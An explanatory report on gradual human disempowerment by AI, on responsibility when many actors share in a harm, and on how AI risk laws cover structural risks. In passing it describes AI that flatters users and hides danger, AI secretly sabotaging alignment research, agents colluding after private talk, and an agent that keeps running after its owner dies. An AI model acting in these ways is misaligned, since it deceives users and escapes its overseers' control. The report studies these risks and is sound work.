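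A warning from AI advisers would not by itself get players out of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, though the advisers might also help verify that rivals were keeping their promises. Even then, the leaders would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and some might happily accept losing power to AI later in return for great power during their own lifetimes.

People may also not want the truth. Davidson tried to build the most convincing version of the scenario. In it, about 20 leading AI companies build models and hundreds of others adapt them for customers. Most customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and they treat warnings from users of more truthful systems as attacks on their status. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but it involves AI that is somewhat misaligned. He guessed that all humans losing power even though developers have solved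 alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He called these notes very rough, so the number is only a rough indication of his view.

The strength of the competitive pressure depends partly on how much it costs to support people. Suppose two groups of firms start with equal capital and earn 10% on it each year. One group reinvests everything, while the other pays out 2% of its capital each year to support people and so grows by 8%. The first group will be twice as large as the second after 38 years. After a century the second group will have only 14% of their combined capital, but its capital and its annual payments will both be about 2,200 times their original size.

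People in this example become extremely rich while their share of the economy shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute disempowerment, where people can't meet their basic needs, if the faster-growing firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The example leaves out who owns the firms that reinvest everything. If the owners are people, they can spend the money on something else.

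### Would institutions stop responding to people?

If wages disappear, workers will have less to spend, so companies will have less reason to make what workers want. A government that taxes AI profits will have less reason to care what its citizens think. The main objection is that people would keep legal control. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, answers a similar worry by noting that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI.

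However, people can keep legal power after losing real control. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends the money. People who nominally own an automated company, or head an automated ministry, could end up in the same position if they only approved what the AI had prepared. The comparison has limits, because British kings lost power partly through open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, and it later replaced James II. An owner who was losing real control might also resist.

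Ownership also depends on a state that protects it, and laws can change. Someone who loses all their savings today can go back to work, but people who lived entirely on dividends or public payments would have nothing to fall back on. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), robots become legal persons in 2030 and people eventually become a minority of the electorate, though people would first have to pass the law that gave robots the vote.

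Davidson's objection is most persuasive when applied to the owners of AI companies and the heads of powerful states. The argument shows how most people could lose their influence, but it gives much less reason to think that these leaders would lose theirs. The more likely result is a different one, in which a small group holds enormous power. This would still be bad for everyone else, and keeping humans in charge would not be enough to prevent it, because the small group would be human. Preventing it would mean spreading ownership and limiting what leaders can do with AI.

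### Could people take their influence back?

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to make losses in another harder to repair. For instance, voters might push for laws that protect jobs, but companies that profit from automation could spend money to influence both voters and legislators. Each time the companies blocked a law, they would grow richer, and the next law would become less likely to pass.

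Davidson replies that a gradual process leaves people time to respond, and that they will understand the problem better once it has begun and have powerful AI to help them. This reply is reasonable if people notice the problem in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the decline in human control may be too subtle to detect until people have ceded their authority. Lock-in could also make a problem too difficult to reverse even after everyone had understood it.

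Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He adds that people act on their interpretation of events, sometimes long before the events occur. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to take away their power may organize against it long before it could do so. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for such a break in society, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. He thinks major conflict is more likely than a quiet slide into irrelevance.

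This is a good reason to doubt that events would go as smoothly as the scenarios suggest. It is weaker evidence about how they would end, because resistance can fail or backfire. A government that feared unrest might automate its police sooner, and people who believed AI was bound to take over might see no point in opposing it. Jedlička says his historical comparisons mainly illustrate recurring patterns. To judge how much protection resistance offers, we would need to know how often people have stopped or redirected a profitable technology, and how long it took.

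### Aligned with whom?

Davidson's most general objection is that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. He thinks the scenario is most distinctive when AI systems don't seek power but are still somewhat misaligned, for example because they aren't fully truthful. He doubts this condition would last, because systems good enough to help with alignment research would soon make their successors better aligned. If they were secretly sabotaging the research, the problem would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

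Whether the scenario needs misaligned AI depends on whom the AI is supposed to be aligned with. If a government uses AI to draft its laws and run its ministries, an engineer could call the AI aligned whether it serves the president personally, each ministry as an institution, or the citizens. An AI that serves the president lets the president govern without officials who might refuse an order. One that serves each ministry may protect the ministry's budget and routines against both the minister and the public. If the AI serves the citizens, somebody has to decide how to combine their conflicting wishes.

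The answer also changes with how widely one looks for effects:

| AI system | Does what its operator intends | Serves the people it deals with | Preserves humanity's long-term influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that hides complaints, for a police chief who wanted less crime | No | No | No |
| The same program, for a chief who wanted fewer complaints | Yes | No | No |
| Hospital software that is better than nurses at checking letters, so that nobody learns to check them | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

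The hospital software is the hardest case because the hospital and its patients are better off with it, so none of them has a reason to object. The loss appears only when many professions have disappeared in the same way and nobody is left who can tell whether the software is still right.

If "aligned" means doing what the operator intends, alignment clearly would not remove the risk of serious harm. For example, the pricing programs that learned to keep prices high benefited their operators at their customers' expense. Whether this kind of alignment would remove the risk of permanent disempowerment depends on the disputed premises about competition and legal control. If "aligned" means acting in humanity's long-term interest, alignment would almost certainly remove the risk, because a system with that aim would avoid disempowering people or help them regain power. But nobody knows how to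 specify such an aim, and a company might not buy a system that put humanity's interests before its own.

Großmann warns against treating every harmful outcome as proof that the AI was misaligned, because that would rule out catastrophes from aligned AI by definition. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People would reasonably have considered the system aligned at the time. If transformers later did great harm, it would make little sense to say that the system had been misaligned all along. Großmann therefore recommends judging a system by a target fixed in advance. He adds that the target can shift, because widespread use of AI may change what people want.

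### Attempts to measure and model the claim

Several experiments from 2026 tested whether AI systems that behave well alone also behave well in groups. In one that Großmann describes, Shen and colleagues built organizations out of AI models trained to follow Anthropic's written principles for Claude. The organizations reached business goals better than single models did, but their solutions were less ethical by the standards in those principles. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents' tendency to conform can lead a whole population to adopt the opposite of the position each agent would take alone. Nakamura and colleagues found that agents with a common goal began to pursue conflicting goals when they could talk privately, though agents that discussed colluding did not always collude.

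As Großmann acknowledges, none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. They also concern groups of AI agents in artificial settings, so they are far from showing that people would lose influence over an economy or a state.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the human side, for one person who takes advice from an AI. Its index of disempowerment at time t is

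Dis = V(alone) − E[V(with advice)],

where V(alone) is how well the person could have achieved their original goals without the AI, and E[V(with advice)] is how well they can expect to achieve the same goals after interacting with it. If the person could have reached a value of 60 alone but can now expect only 45, the index is 15. If good advice raises the value to 80, the index is −20, which means that the AI has given the person more power.

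The index is useful because it separates relying on AI from being worse off for it. But by design, it excludes cases in which the AI changes what the person wants, and such changes are central to the fear that AI will reshape culture. It also can't show what happens to a society, since each person could have a negative index while their government stopped listening to all of them.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in people's real use of language models and suggests how such cases might lead to the larger problem. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people who work alone. If the teams win because they are faster, even though their work reflects human values less well, a growing share of important work will drift away from what people value. The study describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as a more permanent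 and structural kind of disempowerment, so counting worrying conversations would not measure it.

Researchers still lack an agreed measure of society-wide gradual disempowerment. The 2026 paper on military AI calls for a formal framework to define it clearly, and Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still need to find the tipping points beyond which people could not recover their influence. One could start by testing the premise that institutions respond less to people they don't need. Economists already track labour's share of income, and political scientists study how closely laws follow public opinion. If labour's share fell sharply in some countries and their laws still followed the wishes of ordinary voters, that would count against the premise. If laws came to follow only the wishes of those who owned AI companies, that would support Davidson's prediction of concentrated power. Kulveit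 and colleagues' prediction would require that even the owners could no longer get what they wanted.

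## Responsibility when many actors contribute to a harm

If people lost their influence through thousands of separate decisions by companies, voters and officials, it would be hard to say whose fault it was. It is also hard to assign fault for smaller harms, such as the late diagnoses in the hospital case. Philosophers and political scientists have studied this difficulty for decades, mostly in governments, wars and industrial disasters. They distinguish backward-looking responsibility (being answerable for a past harm) from forward-looking responsibility (having the task of preventing a future one). For example, a hospital's new director did not dismiss the nurses but may now have the job of replacing them.

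### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result.

When many actors contribute to a harm, people usually blame whoever is at the top or the organization as a whole. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticizes both responses. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the search for other culprits often ends there. Blaming only the organization treats its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did.

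Thompson prefers to judge individuals, holding them responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. People can meet these conditions without causing the whole harm or foreseeing its details. Perhaps nobody caused a whole oil spill, but particular people caused the failure to take the usual precautions at the well. An executive may not have known which precaution the drilling team would skip, but such lapses are common enough that a competent executive should guard against them. Similarly, the managers who cut their tests to three months could not have known that the errors would fall on patients with rare illnesses, but they knew that long tests exist to find problems nobody has predicted.

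Blame for a harm with many contributors does not have to add up to 100%. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, notes that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of the compensation. Thompson also concedes that judging individuals has a limit, since after a disaster one can blame everyone as much as they deserve and still find the harm out of all proportion to what they did.

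### Barriers to accountability in computing

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computers, in an essay called *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer had removed hardware safeguards that earlier models had, the software contained errors, and operators had become used to dismissing its frequent error messages. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a paper Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to the four barriers to accountability that she identified:

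- Many hands: companies, teams of engineers, bought-in software and hardware all contribute to a system, so it is hard to find the source of a failure.
- Bugs: developers present errors as an inevitable part of programming, for which nobody is to blame.
- The computer as scapegoat: once people have blamed the machine, they stop looking for the people behind it.
- Ownership without liability: software companies keep the rights to their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the damage.

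Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning has made these barriers higher. A company may adapt another company's general model to a narrow purpose. If the adapted model is biased, the fault could lie with the original training, the adaptation, or the original developer's failure to say what the model was suitable for.

Errors are also easier to excuse, because people expect a statistical system to make some. The paper describes a hypothetical skin cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94%. If it achieves that accuracy, its developers can describe every missed cancer as expected. The developers of the five referral tools have the same defence, since each tool stays within its contractual error limit.

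Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem. Better records would show who chose the data, who adapted the model and who approved the release. But it can be unclear whom to blame even when everyone knows who did what.

### Machines that nobody can predict

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias described a different problem, caused by the unpredictability of machines that learn. Normally, an operator who uses a machine according to the manual is responsible for the consequences, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does not work as specified. Both principles assume that the responsible person had control. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use, so the operator and the manufacturer may both be unable to predict what it will do.

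One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns from the flow of passengers. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might prove that the lift will minimize waiting times in the long run, but could not have predicted or prevented this delay. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible.

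This conclusion is too strong if it means that nobody is responsible for anything that went wrong. The manufacturer did not control the delay, but it chose to sell an unpredictable lift, and Matthias acknowledges in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without proper warnings. An AI developer that can't predict a model's next answer can still measure how often the model is wrong.

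A responsibility gap can arise with only one maker, one user and one machine, whereas the problem of many hands involves several contributors and doesn't require a machine. The remedies also differ. A developer that learned to predict its model perfectly would close Matthias's gap, but that wouldn't solve the problem of many hands, because five developers who knew exactly what their tools would do could still blame one another.

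Another responsibility gap appears when an AI agent's owner is missing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper suggests treating the agent like a ship, which a court can seize and sell when the owner is out of reach. This would not help with the problem of many hands, where there are too many candidates for blame.

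### Five skipped tests

Suppose the hospitals share a team of nurses who can catch the errors of two untested tools but not three. All five developers skip the long test, and 1,000 patients receive late diagnoses. The same number would have received late diagnoses if only three or four developers had skipped it.

Lawyers usually begin with the "but for" test, under which an action caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If Developer A had tested its tool, there would still have been four untested tools, and the same 1,000 patients would have suffered. By this standard, A's decision not to test did not cause the harm, and neither did any other developer's. People easily move from calling a risk structural to thinking that nobody is at fault because the test for structural risk and the "but for" test both depend on what one actor could have changed.

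If only A, B and C had skipped the test, each of them would have caused the harm, because any one of them could have prevented it. Once D skips it too, none of them could have prevented the harm alone, so all four are cleared. This result is strange, because a developer should not be able to clear three others by joining them in doing wrong.

Courts met a simpler version of this problem long ago, when two fires merged and burned down a house that either fire could have destroyed alone. The best-known general solution is the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, the legal scholar Richard Wright built it on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and J. L. Mackie. It applies to the five developers as follows:

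1. Take the skipped tests of A, B and C, together with the limit on what the nurses can catch. This set is sufficient for the harm.
2. Remove A's skipped test. The remaining two are not enough to overwhelm the nurses, so A's was a necessary element of the set.
3. Repeat this for the others. There are ten possible sets of three developers, and each developer belongs to six of them.

All five therefore count as causes. If E had run the test, E would not have been a cause, because the sets may include only things that actually happened.

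Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, criticize Wright's theory but report that most scholars consider it an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects to a related idea in an influential summary of American law, because it would let courts treat conduct as a cause even when it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. Each of the five developers' decisions fits that description. But accepting the objection here would mean that none of the decisions caused the harm to the 1,000 patients, even though together they produced it.

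The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports that British and American courts impose liability where there are three factors and any two would have been enough, which is the same structure as the case of the five developers. When the contributions are omissions, however, courts mostly do not impose liability. Suppose a garage fails to repair a car's brakes and the driver then fails to press them. Either omission would have been enough for the crash, and in most such cases neither party would be liable. A developer's lawyer would therefore say that the company omitted a test, while the patients' lawyer would say that it released an untested tool. The choice of description should make very little moral difference.

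Responsibility is even harder to assign when the contributions differ in size. Suppose the nurses can correct 50 errors a day, one large developer's tool makes 60, and four small developers' tools make 5 each. The large developer's errors alone exceed what the nurses can correct, while the small developers' combined 20 do not. Wright's approach would still count a small developer as a cause, because its 5 errors are necessary for a set with only 46 of the large developer's errors to exceed 50. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, courts always hold the large contributor liable but are inconsistent about the small ones.

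The legal philosopher Michael Moore rejects general tests like NESS, and Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, replies that Moore relies too much on his own intuitions. In any case, someone who is a NESS cause of a harm is not necessarily to blame for it. A developer who skipped the test because a trusted laboratory had forged its results would be a cause of the late diagnoses but would have a good excuse.

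### Harming together

The philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion without claiming that each person causes the harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so neither shooter changes the outcome, yet both clearly act wrongly. Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

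Such a principle needs a limit, or a bystander could be added to the group responsible. Parfit therefore defined the group that does the harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. In the shooting, that group is both gunmen. Any three of the five developers could have prevented the harm, so no single group is the smallest. Each developer still belongs to at least one such group of three, while a company that ran the test belongs to none.

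Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) puts more weight on what people intend. He argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are accountable for the harm it does, regardless of how much difference their own part made. His example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew affected the outcome much, but each crew was doing its part in destroying the city.

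Kutz's account fits the engineers and managers inside one AI company better than it fits five rival companies. The engineers share a plan to release the tool early, and none of them can escape responsibility by saying a colleague would have finished the work. Rivals have no common plan, and each would be happy to see the others fail. Kutz treated harms that unconnected people cause, such as pollution, as a harder case. The rivals would become accomplices in his sense if they worked together to block a rule requiring the long test.

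### "If we stop, others will do it"

People who contribute to a harm often say that stopping would achieve nothing because somebody else would take their place. This claim about consequences is sometimes true. In the hospital case, a firm that returned to the long test would reduce the harm by only 2% if careless rivals took most of its customers. The claim is weaker if the replacement would be slower, more expensive or more careful.

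Developers also need to be nearly certain about their rivals. In the threshold case, A's decision matters if exactly two of the other four skip the test. If each skips it with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of this is

6q²(1 − q)².

When q is 90%, the chance is about 4.9%. By running the test, A would then prevent about 49 late diagnoses on average, which may well be worth the expense. When q is 99%, the average falls to 0.6. The excuse therefore works only for a developer with very good evidence that the others will skip the test, and a general impression that the industry is careless is not enough. (Real developers influence one another, so their choices are not independent, and the true chance could be higher or lower.)

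This influence also makes an actor less replaceable than it looks. Suppose one developer's return to the long test has a 10% chance of persuading the other four to follow, which would remove all the harm. The expected reduction in harm is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100%, or nearly 12%.

Being replaceable does not make an actor blameless. If one arsonist burns down a house an hour before another arrives to do the same, the first is not excused because the house would have burned anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the law holds the first arsonist liable for the destruction and not the second. If replaceability were a complete excuse, each of the five developers would be excused by the wrongdoing of the other four.

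The argument is more respectable when the replacement would do more harm. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job in chemical and biological weapons research. George opposes such research, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and push the work further. A strict consequentialist would say that George should accept. Williams thought this ignored the importance of people's own commitments, and that George had reason to refuse. AI companies that say careful developers should stay at the frontier are making the consequentialist's argument. It can be a good one, but only if they are more careful than whoever would replace them and their presence doesn't make other developers hurry.

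Replaceability seems to lower blame when restraint would ruin an actor and help nobody. A small firm that would go bankrupt within a month if it ran the long test is close to acting under compulsion, which Thompson counts as an excuse. A rich firm that would only grow more slowly does not have that excuse. Blame also depends on what else the actor did. A firm can keep selling its product and still publish what it knows about the danger, warn its customers and argue for a rule that would bind everyone.

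The excuse is weakest for actors who helped create the pressure they complain about. When the first of the five software firms shortened its test, the other four were still running the long one, so the first firm could not truthfully say that everyone was doing it. If it later says that competition prevents it from returning to the long test, it is citing competition it started. The firms that followed have a better excuse, though not a complete one.

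Lobbying against a common rule also undermines the excuse. A firm that says "we would stop if the others did" is claiming that only the lack of a common rule keeps it from stopping. If it then spends money to defeat such a rule, either the claim is false or the firm is helping to preserve a situation in which others would take its place if it stopped. Critch and Russell point out that oil companies have made their industry hard to regulate by interfering with regulation in many places, and warn that an AI industry could do the same much faster. A firm may honestly oppose a bill because it is badly drafted, but one would then expect it to propose something better.

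### Young's social connection model

In a 2006 article and in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about harms that result from large numbers of people following accepted rules. She thought that searching for culprits was often the wrong place to begin. Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops. Factory owners, who may break the law, blame low prices. Brands blame competition, and shoppers can't easily find out who made a shirt.

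Young distinguished two models of responsibility. The liability model identifies who is guilty of a particular harm. Under what she called the social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting together. She kept the liability model for particular wrongs, so a factory owner who locks the fire exits is still liable.

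She gave four grounds for deciding who should do how much, which apply to the hospital case like this:

- Power: those with more influence over the process should do more. A hospital chain that buys a third of all referral software can demand longer tests, while a single clinic can't.
- Privilege: those who benefit from the process owe more and can usually afford it. The software firms saved nine months of testing, and the hospitals saved the nurses' wages.
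- Interest: those who want change most should take part, including the victims. Patients with rare illnesses know best what the software gets wrong.
- Collective ability: those who can already act together should use that advantage. Doctors' associations and nurses' unions have members, money and meetings.

In her foreword to Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice*, Martha Nussbaum objected that a purely forward-looking account of responsibility lets wrongdoers off. If people have a duty to work for change and do nothing, then after some time they have failed in that duty, and it seems right to blame them. On that account they would be excused indefinitely, because each neglected task would be replaced by a new one. Young feared that blame makes people defensive and divides those who need to cooperate. That is a good reason to be careful about expressing blame, but some people may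 still deserve it.

Her four grounds also leave actors plenty of room to evade responsibility. A software firm can say that the hospital chain has more power, the chain can say that the firm has profited more, and both can leave the matter to the patients. The problem of many hands then recurs, because it is unclear who should act next.

Thompson's 2014 proposal helps with both difficulties. After an organization fails, investigators should separate individual mistakes from defects in its structure. Specific people should then be responsible for monitoring the structure and changing it, or recommending changes. If they neglect that job and the organization fails again, everyone will know whom to blame, even though many others contributed to the failure. Thompson admits that this solves the problem of many hands by adding more hands, but the added people have more precisely defined duties.

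Thompson criticizes the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for neglecting to investigate individuals. Its report stated that "our aim has not been to assign individual blame" and attributed the disaster partly to a failure of imagination. He objects that nobody can redesign a job without knowing who held it, what they decided and what else they could have done. The same objection would apply if an inquiry into an AI disaster blamed "competitive pressure" without finding out who shortened which test and why.

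His proposal works best inside an organization, because somebody there has the authority to appoint the overseer. Five rival companies have no common superior, so they would have to create the position themselves or accept one created by a government.

### Whether a group can be responsible

If individual blame falls short of the harm, some of the responsibility might belong to the group. This is easiest to defend for organized groups such as companies, which have procedures for making decisions and can change their minds. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argued that a group's decisions can come apart from its members' views. Suppose three directors agree to release a tool only if it is accurate and hospitals can monitor it:

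| | Is it accurate? | Can hospitals monitor it? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two conditions separately, both pass and the company releases the tool, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. It would be odd to blame Directors 2 and 3 as though they had favoured the release. On List and Pettit's view, the company is itself an agent that people can hold responsible.

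Critics reply that only people can deserve blame. Blomberg quotes the legal philosopher John Gardner, who wrote "I am responsible for my actions, and you are responsible for yours." Thompson accepts fines and other sanctions against organizations but points out that individual members bear many of the consequences and that individuals must carry out any reform. A critic could also say that the three directors share the blame for choosing a voting procedure that could produce this result.

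The five developers are a harder case because as a group they have no board, votes or other procedure. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible. If several strangers in a train carriage watch one passenger attack another and could easily stop him together, they are to blame as a group for doing nothing. If it isn't obvious what to do, Held thought they could still be to blame for failing to organize themselves to decide. On this view, the developers could be jointly responsible for never trying to agree on a testing rule.

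Blomberg stays close to Gardner's view but allows for something similar. People may be collectively blameworthy because of an objectionable combination of attitudes, not just because of what each thinks alone. For example, each developer might be willing to run the long test if the others did, while none cares enough to ask them. Each developer's attitude is a minor failing, but the combined result of all five is that 1,000 patients are diagnosed late.

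The main objection to Held is that a set of actors can't have a duty if it can't deliberate. Philosophers who take this position, such as Stephanie Collins, say that each member instead has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. In practice, developers should approach one another and propose a common rule under either view. If a developer makes a serious proposal and gets no answer, it has done its duty on Collins's view, but on Held's it may still belong to a group that failed in its duty.

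## How risk frameworks assign responsibility, and how they could assign it for structural risks

In December 2026, the rules that set out AI developers' duties consist of an EU law, several US state laws, a voluntary US standard and the companies' own policies. Nearly all of them require or advise each developer to assess its own models, but they leave open who should assess what many developers do together.

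### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Providers of models that pose systemic risk, which in the Act concerns large-scale harm from very capable models, must also test those models, assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents.

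The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can now also evaluate a model and restrict access to it, and its fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information three weeks after that date, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these questions and an open letter in which civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare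 about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check such claims, for instance about computing power and test results.

The referral tools in the hypothetical hospital case would probably come under a different part of the Act, which covers high-risk uses such as recruitment software and AI in medical devices. The EU has postponed the duties in that part to December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for products like medical devices. Some organizations will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. But each assessment covers only one organization's use, so five public agencies could share a hiring model and each file a satisfactory assessment without anyone noticing that the model rejects the same applicants at all five.

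### NIST, company policies and state laws

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for any organization that builds or uses AI. The framework divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and it recognizes harm to interconnected systems such as global finance. In practice, an organization applies it to its own systems. The framework also advises organizations to set priorities because their resources are limited. This is sensible, but a firm that can reduce a structural harm by only 2% on its own will probably give that harm low priority.

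Under the policies of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, each company tests its own models against danger thresholds it has chosen. The clauses about competitors let a company adjust its own safeguards in response to what others do, but they don't provide for a joint assessment.

Three American states have turned parts of these policies into law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Their developers must publish a basic report on each model and report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

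California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* compares it with New York's law and with Illinois's SB 315, which adds independent audits starting in 2028 (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

| Framework | Status in December 2026 | Who assesses what | Must anyone assess the combined effect of many developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | In force for model providers, with fines since August 2026 | Each provider of a very capable general-purpose model assesses that model's large-scale risks | No provider has to, though EU officials review developments across companies |
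| **NIST framework** | Voluntary | Each organization assesses the AI systems it builds or uses | No |
| **Developers' policies** | Partly voluntary, but EU and state laws now require similar documents | Each company tests its own models against its own thresholds | No, though some policies recommend rules for the whole industry |
| **California, SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | Each large developer assesses catastrophic risks from its models under a framework it publishes | No, though the state will publish pooled summaries of incidents from 2027 |
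| **New York, RAISE Act** | In force from January 2027 | Each large developer does the same, and reports on risks from models it uses internally | No, though a state office and a university centre will review the companies' frameworks |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | In force from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Each large developer has similar duties, and an independent auditor checks its compliance every year | No |

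So far the federal government has only voluntary arrangements, including the White House accord, and several bills that Congress has not passed. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what the party would do about AI.

### What these duties leave out

Audits check whether a company keeps its promises. Suppose each of the five software firms publishes a framework that promises a three-month test, and runs one. Auditors could then approve all five firms, even though the short tests are the problem.

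Definitions can also exclude structural harms. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A thousand late diagnoses spread over several years and hundreds of hospitals would not qualify, even if more than 50 patients died.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress has a similar limit. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a judge could halt a model at the government's request only if the model posed a near-term risk above the same thresholds and the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If five developers each released a model that risked $300 million in damage from cyberattacks, the total would be $1.5 billion, but no single model would reach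 the threshold.

The size of the penalties matters too. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, $1 million is 0.002% of revenue. If breaking the rule let the company release a product early and earn an extra $100 million, it would still gain $99 million after paying the fine for a first violation. The largest EU fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, so at a 7% chance of that penalty, the expected fine would exceed the gain. Fines of this size could change the incentives in a race, but only if the rule they enforce covers the conduct that makes the race dangerous.

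### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. Between September and November 2025, the panel rated 24 kinds of risk, including "competitive dynamics", meaning races between developers or states that make the release of unsafe systems more likely.

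Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the panelists thought it had a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. With pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their average estimate fell to about 7%, a steeper drop than for dangerous capabilities, which went from 21.5% to about 12%.

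The second scenario assumes that companies and governments make the effort to deal with races. Getting them to make that effort is the hard part of a collective action problem, so the study doesn't show that races are easy to deal with. It also didn't specify the measures, so one panelist may have imagined a treaty and another a few voluntary audits.

"Catastrophic" also covered a wide range of outcomes, since either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion would count. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to about $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A panelist who expected a stock market crash could therefore have given the same answer as one who expected a war.

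The panel also rated how responsible seven types of actor were for addressing each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all the risks. Members of the public affected by AI were among the most vulnerable but typically received only 2 or 3 for responsibility.

The study defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (who should lead), capability (who has the skills and resources) and causal influence (who contributes to the harm). But it used a single rating, and for structural risks an actor can rank high on one of these and low on another. A developer in a close race contributes to the danger but may be unable to slow the race alone, while a legislature that trains no models could slow it for everyone. Both might get a 4 for different reasons, and they would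 need different duties.

These are opinions, and the panel was largely self-selected. Some members nominated themselves through a public form, and 20% of the 826 people whose invitations could be tracked completed the survey. Panelists rated the severity only of risks in which they claimed expertise, so 68 people rated competitive dynamics. People who choose to study AI races probably worry about them more than others do. The study acknowledges this, and adds that subject experts tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The 95% confidence interval for the 16.6% figure runs from 12% to 21.6%, but it reflects only variation within the panel, and the whole panel could be wrong in the same direction.

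### Strict liability

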